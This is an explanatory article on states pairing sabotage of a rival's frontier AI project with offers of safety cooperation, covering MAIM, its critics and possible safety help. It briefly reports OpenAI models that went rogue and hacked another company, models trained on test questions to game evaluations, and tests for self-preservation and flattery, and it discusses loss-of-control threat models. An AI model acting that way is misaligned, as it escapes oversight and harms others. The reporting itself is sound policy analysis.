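# Pairing coercion against a rival's AI project with offers of safety cooperation

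## What does it mean to pair coercion with safety cooperation?

Pairing coercion with safety cooperation is a proposed way for one state to deal with a rival state's "frontier" AI project, meaning one that aims to build systems more capable than any that exist. The state that feels threatened (the coercing state) uses threats or limited damage to make its rival (the target state) stop or slow the project. It also offers to help the target build AI more safely, for instance by sharing research on keeping AI systems under human control, methods for testing them, or warnings about accidents. The proposal is a response to the worry that, after an attack, the target may rebuild hurriedly and with less care than before.

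### Why a state might attack a rival's AI project

The best-known account of the motive comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. It describes two fears, and the same project can cause both.

One fear is that a state that alone possessed superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would dominate the others. It might use the AI to find weapons or defenses that cancel its rivals' nuclear deterrents, such as a way to track every submarine or a missile shield that works. The other fear is that the rival loses control of its system, so that the AI acts in ways nobody can stop or correct. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation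 designs the next. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human pace. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. They consider loss of control the likely result of running this process at full speed with today's safeguards, and the harm would spread beyond one country.

A state can feel threatened by a rival's AI project whether the project succeeds or fails, but safety help addresses only the fear of failure. A state that mainly fears being dominated if the project succeeds has little reason to make it more reliable, and some reason not to.

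People have considered similar coercion before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The three authors derive a deterrence regime from these fears and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" of the nuclear age. Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and this expectation should deter it. The authors think MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers, because data centers are hard to hide and defend.

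The possible attacks form an escalation ladder. The lowest rung is espionage, which a state uses to learn what its rival is building. The next is covert sabotage that makes a system train badly or equipment fail. Open cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply come after that, followed by physical strikes on the same targets. The top rung is wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want both sides to know the rungs in advance, so that neither mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They also expect the standoff to push states toward inspections and eventually cooperation.

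MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) is a critical reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. It accepts that states will respond when a rival races ahead, and it considers the ladder useful because each step gives the target a chance to back down. Its main objection concerns the red line, the act that is supposed to trigger an attack. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as that line. But AI is already speeding up AI research gradually, so a developer can approach the line in steps too small to justify a strike. A foreign intelligence service would also have to judge from outside what the developers themselves find hard to predict.

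### Has any state done it?

As of early December 2026, no one was known to have publicly attributed an attack on a frontier AI project to a state. Such attacks may still have happened unnoticed, since covert sabotage works best when the victim mistakes it for an ordinary fault.

The closest confirmed case to coercion against a rival's AI project came during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. On March 1, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centers, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), the strikes caused structural damage, cut power and set off fire-suppression systems, whose water did further damage. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) calls this the first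 deliberate physical attack on private-sector data centers in military history. However, these were commercial cloud sites, and Iran was retaliating for airstrikes. Its state media justified the Bahrain attack by alleging that the site supported American military and intelligence work. Nothing suggests that Iran was trying to stop anyone from developing a more capable AI.

In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards went further and claimed to have struck an American "AI center" in Bahrain that they said helped guide attacks. Vedomosti's *Иран заявил об ударе по ИИ-центру США в Бахрейне* (2026) relayed the claim from the Iranian agency Tasnim. The Guards are the only source for it, and even if the claim is true, the target would have been an AI system in military use.

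The public accusations between the United States and China concern copying and spying. In September 2026, three American agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency, said that DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers had been extracting the capabilities of American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Beijing denied this (Chan 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). Such extraction leaves the original model intact. Allegations followed in November that a suspected Chinese operative had targeted the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. China denies them, and *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* (2026), from Georgetown University's research center CSET, stresses that they do not prove that any technology changed hands. China accuses the National Security Agency of attacking its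 National Time Service Center, which is not an AI project (Feng 2026, *China rejects US cyber smear*).

States seem to have the opportunity to coerce a rival's AI project through hacking. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that security reviews found OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, poorly protected against government-backed hackers.

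### Why damage usually means delay

An attack on an AI project destroys only part of what the developer has, and the staff keep their knowledge. MIRI points out that developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to a version saved before the sabotage, so they lose little beyond the work done since then. Malicious software aimed at hardware tends to reach only some of it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected about 11 percent of those it could have hit. AI chips are spread across many places under different operators, who can cut the power once they notice something wrong. In two tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, but both projects continued at a slower pace. MIRI had yet to see a game in which sabotage, or even physical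 strikes, halted development. A handful of games is weak evidence, as MIRI acknowledges, and their outcomes partly reflect what the designers and players already believed.

Hendrycks and colleagues think more highly of sabotage, which they call relatively easy, but they too describe the result as a stalemate that "postpones" superintelligence.

An attack can still cause a long delay. *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that the Amazon sites Iran hit in March were still offline in mid-September. Brookings likewise describes large training clusters as costly and slow to rebuild. A delay of half a year may be very valuable to a state that is close behind.

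The UAE had planned a 5-gigawatt AI campus on a single site of about ten square miles. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named the first part of it, Stargate UAE, as a possible target. Six people familiar with the matter, all speaking anonymously, later told Reuters that the government was revising the plan (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). Four of them expected a network of centers spread across the country. Officials were also considering underground halls, sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, and air defenses. The first phase was to go ahead with some added protection. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said that work was progressing as planned. If the sources' account is right, the threat made the project harder to hit and probably harder to monitor, without making it smaller.

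Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data center takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, which is one reason they doubt that a state could escape MAIM by hardening its data centers this way.

### The rushed rebuild

If sabotage only delays the target's AI project and the target then starts again, the coercing state has to care about how the target rebuilds. Coercion is paired with offers of safety cooperation on the hypothesis that a target rebuilding under threat will cut its safety margin, meaning the time, testing and oversight that a developer keeps between what it could do and what it judges safe to do.

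For example, suppose the target needs nine more months to develop a system and three to test it, and believes its rival will finish in fourteen months. It can test fully and still finish first, in month twelve. An attack then delays it by five months. With full testing, it would now finish in month seventeen, three months after its rival. Without testing, it would finish in month fourteen and tie. The target now has to skip testing to avoid losing, even though the attack hasn't made anyone there indifferent to safety.

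A target that expects to lose its data centers to another strike also has a reason to use them quickly while they stand and to hide the work. Secrecy shuts out the foreign experts and outside evaluators who might have caught a fault. Hendrycks and colleagues argue more generally that rivalry leads officials to accept more risk. They warn that governments in an AI race might accept a chance of losing control above ten percent if the alternative were to fall behind. By comparison, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the tolerable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

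The last link is that an accident in the rebuilt project could hurt the state that attacked it. Harm from a failing AI system can cross from one organization to another. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had hacked into Hugging Face, another technology company (The New York Times, *OpenAI says two of its models went rogue*, 2026). This case is evidence only about how far an accident can spread, since OpenAI was not rebuilding after an attack by a state.

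All this remains a hypothesis. No attack on a frontier project is publicly known, so there is no rebuilt project to examine, and the reasoning could be wrong in several ways. Sabotage might leave the target so short of chips that its researchers have months to spend on testing. A developer who suspects tampering has good reason to inspect its model more closely than before. The arithmetic above also assumes that the coercing state continues its own project. If it held back too, the target would lose much of its reason to hurry.

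### Threats, help and promises

Four terms from the study of coercion come up often in this subject, and a quarrel between neighbors illustrates them. Two houses share a wall. One owner wants to weld in the garage, and the other is afraid of fire.

- "If you start welding, I will report you to the fire inspector" is **deterrence**, a threat meant to keep someone from beginning.
- "I will report you every week until you stop" is **compellence**, pressure to end or undo something already under way.
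- "If you stop, I will help you pay for a safe workshop" is an **inducement**, a benefit in return for a change of conduct.
- "If you stop, I will withdraw my reports and file no more" is an **assurance**, a promise that the threatened harm will end or never come.

Promising to help a rival and promising to stop coercing it are separate commitments, and a state can keep one while breaking the other. It could share excellent testing methods with the rival and then sabotage one of its training runs. Coercion can work without an inducement, but it always needs some assurance that the target won't be punished if it complies, because otherwise the threat gives it no reason to comply. The political scientist Reid Pauly describes an "assurance dilemma" in which whatever makes a threat more believable tends to make the promise of restraint less believable.

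Threats also differ in how they work. MIRI distinguishes denial, which persuades the target that its attempt will fail (such as cutting off the garage's electricity), from punishment, which makes even a successful attempt not worthwhile (such as a heavy fine). Most of the MAIM ladder is denial. MIRI doubts that delay alone can deter a state that believes its survival is at stake, so it expects the coercing state to end up relying on the top rung, where the danger of war is greatest.

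Safety help is an unusual inducement. A state normally withholds a reward until the other side complies. But a coercing state that fears an accident should want the target to have good safety methods, especially if the target refuses to stop. Withholding them for leverage preserves the danger that the offer was meant to reduce.

### When the offer comes

The meaning of an offer of safety cooperation depends on when it is made. Before any attack, the offer accompanies a deterrent threat. The target's project is intact, nobody has done damage that a government must respond to, and the target can accept help without appearing to give in to force. But it may see little need to accept if it doubts that the attack will come.

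While attacks continue, the offer of safety cooperation becomes part of compellence. The target is losing equipment or time, and it must decide whether to accept advice, software or visiting experts from the state attacking it. Any assurance at this stage has to cover the attacks already in progress, and the coercing state can show that it is sincere only by halting them.

Under the rushed-rebuild hypothesis, safety help is most relevant after the attacks stop, when the target is choosing how to rebuild. At that point the coercing state can still threaten to resume the attacks, and the target knows what its rival is willing to do.

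Covert sabotage blurs these stages. Hendrycks and colleagues note that some forms of it leave few visible signs, so a target might be discussing shared safety research in what it believes is peacetime while its rival is already damaging its project. Unnoticed sabotage can slow a project, but it cannot coerce the target, because the target does not know there is a demand to meet. Once the target discovers the sabotage, it will reassess every earlier offer of help.

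## Who has proposed combining pressure and cooperation, and how?

Since 2023, several writers on AI strategy have discussed how a state might put pressure on a rival's AI project and still cooperate with that rival. They disagree about whether pressure or cooperation should come first. Most use "cooperation" to mean inspections, a joint slowdown or a share of AI's economic benefits, and only a few mention help with safety.

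### Proposals before MAIM

In an early proposal, many states would first agree to restrict AI development and then use force against violators. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called in *TIME* magazine in 2023 for an international moratorium on frontier AI development. According to MIRI, he wanted the states that signed it to be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement violated it.

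In 2024, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published essays proposing strategies that depended on staying ahead of rivals. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) count both men among the advocates of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as capable as the most competent people in every cognitive field. Amodei held that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states do. Aschenbrenner wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". In such a race, a state avoids anything that slows its own developers and tries to slow its rival's. If it negotiates at all, it does so from a large lead.

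Hendrycks and colleagues cite Aschenbrenner's essay as an aggressive call to seize a monopoly, and they doubt that a rival would wait for the leader's terms. They expect China to act against an American project well before the United States had superintelligence and could dictate terms to it.

### Threat first, cooperation later

Hendrycks and colleagues also reject a voluntary moratorium, because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They conclude that states will break treaties unless the treaties are backed by force, so their plan begins with the threat of force.

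Hendrycks and colleagues propose that each state use the threat of sabotage to demand openness from its rivals, including inspections, rather than relying on spies alone. The target has a reason to agree, because a rival that can tell a dangerous project from a data center running consumer services can leave the data center alone. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let unarmed foreign aircraft fly over their territory to show that they are not hiding missile deployments. Over time, states could add shared mechanisms for switching projects off.

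The last step comes after AI has made both sides richer and relations have eased. The states could then supervise a slow intelligence recursion together, accepting very little risk, and negotiate how to share the benefits. The three authors don't say how they would divide those benefits or who would decide when relations had eased enough.

The target therefore receives an early assurance that inspected civilian sites will be safe from attack and, much later, an inducement of shared benefits. The sequence includes no offer of safety research in between, although its authors fear that a hurried project might lose control of its AI during that period.

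Hendrycks and colleagues deny advocating attacks. They say they are describing how states will behave, much as Cold War analysts described mutual assured destruction without wanting a nuclear war. This defense is only partly convincing, since they also advise states to expand their stock of cyberattacks against AI projects.

Six months after the original paper, Hendrycks answered his critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), written with Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs. They call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation" and argue that governments won't hurry to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that a standoff gives them one. To deter a rival, a state has to watch the rival's projects, explain what it will not tolerate, and be able to stop a violation. An enforceable treaty would require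 the same abilities. They add that deterrence can push reluctant states into arrangements that benefit both sides.

Hendrycks and Khoja also want to direct the threat at especially risky methods, above all a recursion, so that the rival turns to safer ones. This part of their proposal comes closest to safety cooperation, but the target would receive no help and would widen its safety margin to avoid sabotage. For this to work, the coercing state must be able to see which methods the target uses and must spare the careful ones. If it attacks every project that advances quickly, the target gains nothing from caution.

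They compare MAIM with "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". They argue that nuclear deterrence threatens a response after an attack, whereas MAIM stops a project before it succeeds. But they wrote this in September 2025, five months before the war with Iran began. Preemption had not by then produced the stable standoff they hope for in AI.

### Can a threat buy inspections?

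David Abecassis, who wrote the MIRI critique, finds the demand for transparency circular. A coercing state can make a believable threat only if it can tell when the target has crossed the red line. That requires inspections, which the threat was meant to obtain.

The only solution Abecassis sees is for the coercing state to threaten something other than the AI project it fears, such as data centers with no clear link to dangerous AI, or assets unrelated to AI. It could do this without knowing much about the project. Abecassis thinks that a demand backed by such a threat would be unprecedented and that states would have good reason to resist it as blackmail. If a target did give in, the coercing state would have to examine whatever it was shown with great suspicion.

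Hendrycks and Khoja don't answer this point directly, but they do describe how a state could begin without inspections, by spying. They consider this easy because security at most AI companies is lax. Spying would give the state enough rough knowledge to make an imprecise threat, which they argue can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the power grid. Inspections could later allow the two sides to agree on more precise limits.

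This reply resolves the circularity only as long as the spying works. A target that has just been sabotaged will probably look for the intruders and shut them out. The coercing state may therefore know least about the project during the rebuild, when it most wants to know whether anyone is testing the new system.

Abecassis would rather draw the red line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power, because foreign governments can watch these more easily than research. This would also delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. In his conclusion, he calls for research on combining threats with "inducements and credible assurances for benefits sharing", but he doesn't develop these into a plan.

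### Why would the target stop?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), of the American research organization RAND, raised a more basic problem in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argued that halting an AI project would leave a state about as badly off as a successful attack on it, because the state loses the program either way. A state in this position might as well continue and hope that the attack fails.

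Suppose the target values a finished project at 100 and expects sabotage to succeed 60 percent of the time. Continuing is then worth 40 on average and stopping is worth nothing, so the threat of sabotage alone will not persuade the target to stop, even if it is credible. The coercing state has to offer a benefit worth more than 40 for stopping, or add a punishment that the target considers as bad as losing more than about 67, since the target would suffer it only when an attack succeeds. It could also combine a smaller punishment with a smaller benefit.

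However, the benefit has to fit the demand. Safety methods are most useful to a state that is still building advanced AI, so they are a poor reward for giving it up altogether. They make more sense when the demand is to proceed slowly or avoid a recursion. A share of the economic gains, or a rival's promise to hold back too, would be a better reward for a full stop.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer the RAND objection mainly with more pressure. They say a target that carries on must spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and its rivals can keep escalating to more severe attacks. If the target hardens its sites and refuses to negotiate, it gives them ample evidence of hostile intent. They doubt that any state expecting such a response would pursue dominance whatever the consequences.

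The RAND researchers also think the threats would make war more likely. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates the argument that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Like MIRI, he doubts that either country could reliably tell when to attack. Rehman and colleagues feared that each side would study the other with near-paranoid attention, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

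Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They also reject the charge that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive", because in their view the bid for total dominance is coercive and the threat is self-defense. They are probably right that a state that expects a rival to dominate it will consider sabotage whatever strategists write. But the RAND objection also concerns preparation, since a state that builds up its capacity for cyberattacks and announces that it is ready to use them may alarm a rival that had no plan to dominate anyone.

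Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare the risk of nuclear escalation under deterrence with the risk in an open race, and say they cannot determine which is higher.

### Delaney's estimate

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Oscar Delaney estimates the probability that the target would back down. He breaks the MAIM argument into three claims. For simplicity, he treats the United States as the target and China as the coercing state, but he notes that the roles could be reversed and that Russia may have even more reason to attack.

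1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Delaney gives this about 70 percent.
2. If so, China will take action against American AI that delays it by at least six months. He gives this about 60 percent.
3. If both are true, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. He gives this about 60 percent as well.

Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent for the outcome in which MAIM works as a description of the world.

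He weighs reasons for and against each claim. He questions the first by noting that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every nuclear weapon, so China might remain safe. The political scientist James Fearon makes this case at length in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Fearon argues that a state can always hide or move some of its weapons, or deliver them by other routes, and that no government could test a disarming strike in advance. Leaders who believed him would have less reason to sabotage a rival's AI project.

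Against the second claim, Delaney points out that China may fear American retaliation or expect to catch up quickly enough that sabotage is unnecessary. On the third, he thinks that the American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, but that officials could still see backing down as weakness.

The figures are one researcher's judgments, and small changes in each would change the result considerably. The first two claims together have a probability of 42 percent, and in 40 percent of those cases the United States doesn't back down. This gives a probability of about 17 percent, which Delaney doesn't calculate, that China seriously delays American AI and the United States carries on anyway. That is only somewhat less likely than successful coercion. Some of these cases would end in open war, but the rest could lead to the rushed rebuild that safety help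 is meant to make less dangerous.

Delaney also explains what could make it easier for the United States to back down. If China sabotaged American AI projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate. But a China worried enough to attack would probably also accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown, which would make a deal more attractive. The United States might also avoid admitting that it had yielded by attributing the slowdown to its own safety concerns. Shared safety work could support that explanation, though Delaney doesn't suggest it for this purpose.

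He is less hopeful about American promises. The United States could pledge never to use superintelligence to overthrow the Chinese government, but nobody could enforce the pledge once the country was dominant. He considers writing the pledge into the AI itself, so that American systems would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block any attempt to build an AI without the same restriction. He thinks the United States may be unwilling to limit itself this much.

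### Proposals that put reassurance first

Other authors begin with the promise or the benefit. Karl Mueller, one of the three RAND critics, asks in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues how a state can prevent attacks on its own AI project. It can protect the project so that an attack would fail and threaten to retaliate. It can also "reassure and reward" the potential attacker. In this last approach, the project's owner makes the offer to the state that might sabotage it, whereas a coercing state would make its offer to the project's owner.

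Mueller suggests joint development and technology exchange between American and Chinese companies, openness to calm suspicions about American ambitions, and even deliberately leaving American data centers exposed to attack. He reasons that states sometimes start disastrous wars because the alternative looks hopeless, as Japan did in 1941. A state that expects to lose the AI race completely might feel the same way, so making losing more bearable also makes an attack less tempting. He writes that such rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behavior. He considers the approach ambitious for the United States and China at present, but more promising for other countries.

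He also warns that a state cannot combine these approaches freely. It cannot fully protect its data centers and also leave them exposed as a sign of good faith. Sharing technology may calm a rival but also make the rival more capable of attacking. Openly attacking the rival's AI strengthens the impression that the state is a threat. This last warning applies especially to a state that wants to sabotage a project and then offer to help it.

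Mueller's later strategy relies less on winning over the rival. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry resilient and develop ways to counter AI-enabled military forces, rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

Mazarr goes furthest in renouncing the threat. Under what he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress. The United States would make this its official doctrine and be open about its military posture. The two governments could then add confidence-building measures and coordinate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Mazarr concedes that the two sides trust each other too little to rely on promises alone, so he adds better intelligence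 about the other side's progress, continued investment so that neither falls far behind, and above all resilience. Each state would hide, scatter and harden its AI facilities, and would keep the ability to retaliate if attacked.

Mazarr disagrees sharply with Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, about protecting AI projects. He thinks protection keeps the peace because it makes an attack pointless. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their data centers, because a fortified project looks like a bid for dominance. Delaney infers that someone who favors MAIM might want American developers to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what they are doing and can use hacking instead of missiles.

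Whether rivals need to be able to wreck each other's AI projects depends on how superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to come through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so that no state faces a single moment when it must act or submit. In that case, neither side needs this ability. But if one state could leap ahead suddenly, its rival might find a well-protected project intolerable. Mazarr accepts that a single, profound threshold could change how leaders think.

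Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, propose exclusion rather than sabotage as the form of pressure. They argue that ordinary arms control won't work for AI because military and civilian systems look so much alike that inspectors would have to see a state's most valuable secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would set rules to make military AI recognizable, such as requiring digital watermarks or separate hardware. Those who followed the rules could receive advanced military AI or security guarantees, while outsiders would face tighter restrictions.

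Companies would join a cartel for commercial reasons. Vaynman and Volpe recall that American chemical firms could have lost $600 million a year if excluded from the markets governed by the Chemical Weapons Convention. A cartel could apply similar pressure without damaging anything.

However, the cartel proposal has two conditions. Cheating must bring only a small and short-lived advantage, and the first state to develop AGI must not gain the power to eliminate its adversaries. MAIM is based on the fear that the first state would gain that power. A government that shares this fear can't simply add the cartel to MAIM as its cooperative half, because it believes the advantage from cheating would be too large.

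### Joining the two

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum come closest to explicitly combining pressure and cooperation. They suggest that deterrence could give researchers more time to solve the safety problems of advanced AI, and that cooperation could raise the chance of finding solutions each year. The joint work they list includes techniques for AI safety, ways to prevent severe misuse, and common procedures for evaluating AI systems and aligning them (getting them to act as people intend).

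Safety progress depends on the time available multiplied by the pace of research, so hostility can cancel the benefit of a delay. If sabotage doubles the available time from two years to four but the resulting hostility halves the pace of safety research, the states make no more progress than they would have without sabotage. The two philosophers acknowledge that too much hostility could undermine most cooperation. They are confident that states should pursue cooperation but unsure whether they should pursue deterrence at all. They also expect deterrence to weaken over time, because better algorithms and chips will let developers build advanced AI without huge data centers that a rival can find and attack.

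Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain what cooperation has to achieve with a simple game, in which only the order of the payoffs matters. As advocates of racing see it, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this view underrates the dangers of a race and the benefits of cooperation. In their version, both states get 5 if they hold back and 1 if they race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each state then does best by holding back if it expects the other to hold back, and by racing if it expects the other to race.

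In this revised game, both states prefer mutual restraint without being bribed, but each needs confidence that the other will hold back. Pressure can make racing less attractive, but an actual attack may also convince the target that its rival will never hold back, which would make racing the target's best choice again.

None of these authors sets out a plan for offering safety help to a project that a rival has already attacked, but their proposals contain several parts that such a plan could use.

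| Source | Part that a plan could use | What it leaves open after an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Sites that accept inspection are spared | Whether a rebuilt frontier project could also qualify |
| Hendrycks and Khoja | Sabotage threatens only the riskiest methods | How the target would learn safer ones |
| Delaney | The coercing state slows its own AI as well | How a damaged target could trust that it had |
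| Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues | Benefits continue as long as both sides behave well | How a state that has attacked could reassure anyone |
| Mazarr | A formal pledge not to attack | What the pledge is worth once someone has attacked |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Joint research on AI safety | How it would survive the hostility |

These proposals can't be combined as they stand, because Mazarr's pledge would remove the threat that Hendrycks and colleagues rely on to obtain inspections. A coercing state could instead promise to spare a rebuilt project that met agreed safety conditions, while still threatening one that didn't. It would then have to specify those conditions, the safety methods it would share to help the target meet them, and whether that help would continue if relations broke down again.

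## What could be offered, and have rivals shared safety technology before?

A coercing state could offer its rival many kinds of safety help, from papers anyone can download to instruments for checking what runs inside a data center. The rival would also learn something about building more powerful AI from most of them, and a few would require experts from both countries to work together for years.

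### What a rival could learn

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compared four areas of technical work by the danger of sharing them. For each area they asked whether joint work would advance the most capable AI anywhere, whether it would help the rival in particular, whether it would expose other national secrets, and whether it would let the rival do deliberate harm. A partner could do such harm by planting a backdoor, a hidden way into a system that the two sides had built together. In brief, they found:

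| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (checking claims about an AI system or data center) | Unlikely in most cases | Avoidable if checks cover only facts both sides know | Possibly, about chips and data-center security | A backdoor could let one side fake compliance |
| Protocols (written rules and good practice) | Very unlikely | Very little | Avoidable by leaving out sensitive topics | A state may bend a standard to its own advantage |
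| Infrastructure (shared computers and software) | Possibly, since the tools have many uses | Unlikely to go unnoticed | Possibly, if it builds on national systems | Misuse of computing power, or tampering |
| Evaluations (tests of what a system can or will do) | Mostly indirectly | Yes, if testers share ways to draw out a model's best performance | Yes, in fields such as cyberattack | Joint testers may get access to the models |

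Bucknall and colleagues judge verification research and protocols to be easier areas for rivals to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise against the harder two. They rank the areas only by risk and leave the benefits to later research, which limits the ranking's use in planning an offer. Protocols, for example, are safe to share largely because they record what both sides already know, so a target rebuilding in a hurry might learn very little from them. The ranking also assumes ordinary rivalry, and an attack would change parts of it.

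### Published research

The easiest offer to make is safety research that the coercing state's developers already publish, or have withheld but could release. The target's researchers can read a paper or run its code without meeting anyone or telling their own government where the idea came from. Much research already passes between the United States and China this way. According to Bucknall and colleagues, Chinese researchers became the most frequent foreign co-authors of American AI safety papers in 2017 and remained so, although most American safety papers have no foreign author.

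Published safety research gives the target little reason to comply, because the target can use it either way. To offer more, the coercing state would have to persuade its companies to release methods they keep private, and some of those are private because they make better products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example of a method that made models both safer and more useful. People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a technique that reliably keeps an AI system from copying or improving itself without human approval would be more suitable to offer, as long as explaining it reveals no commercial or military secrets.

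The value of such research may depend on which country is ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss the argument that safety research needs powerful models, since findings from weaker systems may not hold for stronger ones. If so, the leading state could warn its rival of faults that the rival's own systems have not yet shown. The rival would also learn something from the warning about what more advanced systems can do.

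### Evaluation methods and test sets

Developers use evaluations to find out, for example, whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon or deceive the people it works for. The coercing state could share test questions, scoring rules, the software that runs the tests, or advice on organizing a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave before outsiders can. Ready-made tests could save months of work for a developer short of time.

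Sharing testing methods could make the rival's model more capable. Testers have to draw out a model's best performance to learn the worst it could do, and the same techniques will work for a developer. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of the instruction to "think step by step", which is useful in evaluations and also greatly improved models' results on many tasks. A good test of a dangerous skill also gives anyone trying to build that skill a way to measure progress. And tests for cyberattack or weapons knowledge may contain expertise that a government wants to keep secret.

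A target can also cheat by training its model on the test questions, which raises the model's score without making it safer. Test questions get into training data by accident in ordinary AI development, and a target that had to pass a test to avoid another attack would have a strong reason to put them there on purpose. The coercing state could keep a second set of questions secret, but then the target couldn't check that they were fair and would have to let its rival query the model. Bucknall and colleagues point to early demonstrations of testing environments that keep the test data private, which might ease the first of these difficulties.

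Sharing only the software avoids most of this. Britain's AI safety institute has released a testing framework called Inspect, and a foundation in Singapore has released one called Moonshot. Anyone can use either framework to run their own questions.

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, proposes that the United States and China discuss how to structure a red team without sharing specialist knowledge in fields such as biology or explaining how they prompt models to reveal sensitive data. This line seems sensible, but it would leave the target of coercion with fairly general advice, some of which may be unnecessary. Singer reports that the Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described its results as similar to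 his company's.

Singer also rejects a "chips for safety" trade, in which the United States would ease its export controls on AI chips in return for Chinese safety commitments. At the first official talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side sent diplomats who wanted the controls lifted. A target may want computing power far more than test questions, but a frightened rival is least willing to supply computing power.

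### Joint testing

Joint testing goes further, because one side's experts examine the other side's models. The target would gain testers who don't share its staff's blind spots, but it would also show them where its system fails.

The rivals OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated on safety in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published what it found. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up For Research On Hallucinations, Jailbreaking* quotes OpenAI calling this the "first major cross-lab exercise in safety and alignment testing". Anthropic tested for flattery of users, attempts at self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, among other things. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reported that the tests found flaws in both companies' models. The exercise went ahead even though relations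 were poor at the time. SQ Magazine, a technology site, noted that Anthropic had restricted OpenAI's access to its Claude models for breaking the terms of service. The tests covered only models that were already open to the public.

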